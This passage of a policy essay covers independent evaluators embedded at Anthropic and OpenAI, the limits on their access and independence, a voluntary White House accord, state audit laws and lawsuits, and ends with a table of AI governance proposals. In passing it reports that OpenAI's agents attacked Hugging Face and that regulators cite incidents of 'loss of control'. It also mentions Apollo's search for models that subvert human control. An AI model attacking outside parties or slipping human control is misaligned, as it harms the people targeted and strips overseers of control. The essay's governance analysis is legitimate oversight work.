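After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to bring independent evaluators into his company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The White House accord of 29 September then committed its signatories to outside audits, but the accord is voluntary.

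Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October, it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

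METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. The two aims conflict here, because evidence that would help the public judge how far ahead Anthropic was might also help less careful developers catch up. METR described what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still had to trust its interpretation, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure what much of the evidence meant. A regulator or legislative committee could examine the full evidence in private.

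Independence is also a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

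OpenAI's programme is much narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as the four assessors. METR will begin with a single large training run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

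Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own terms confirm much of this. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, tell the public when OpenAI has refused.

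Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that they can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It may do so, but Altman's promise is still unfulfilled, and the assessors have no legal right to enforce it.

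The accord now has some deadlines. After meeting with the companies in early December, the White House said they had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. But each company still chooses its auditor, and missing a deadline carries no legal penalty.

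Companies covered by Illinois's audit law cannot opt out of it, as they could with a voluntary accord. How much any such law achieves depends on who selects and pays the auditors, whether they can demand records, and how large the penalties are. A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that earns billions. Congress can also override state laws, and no state can audit how the federal government uses AI.

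Courts can enforce older laws as well. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a court can compel a company to hand over documents, but lawsuits usually begin after the harm has occurred.

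The table compares the proposals by how they would affect each aim if they worked as intended.

| Proposal | Limiting the strongest actor | Limiting who can cause mass harm | Who holds the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Makes its lead much larger | Helps if security is good | The project's leaders and the government |
| Several regulated projects | Helps, if they stay independent | Leaves more models to protect | Each developer, and the regulator |
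| Selling older models' parameters to rival projects | Helps a lot | Creates more targets for thieves | The regulator that approves buyers |
| Tiered access for legislatures, courts and auditors | Helps them check the executive | Adds little danger | Developer and government now; the law could guarantee access |
| Published rules for models | Helps a little | Almost no effect | The developer |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Helps if access is deep | Almost no effect if auditors work on site | Whoever grants access |
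| Whistleblower protection | Helps while people still do the work | Little danger with a secure channel | The employer at first, then the courts |
| Data centres in several democracies | Helps a little | More sites to protect | The host, the owner and the chip supplier |
| Competition law | Helps, but slowly | Depends on what rivals receive | The courts |
| Public ownership | Limits owners but may strengthen ministers | Little effect by itself | Whoever controls the public shares |
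| Joint project modelled on Intelsat | Limits any one country, but not the group | Helps if the partners can keep it secure | The United States, or any four founders, on major decisions |
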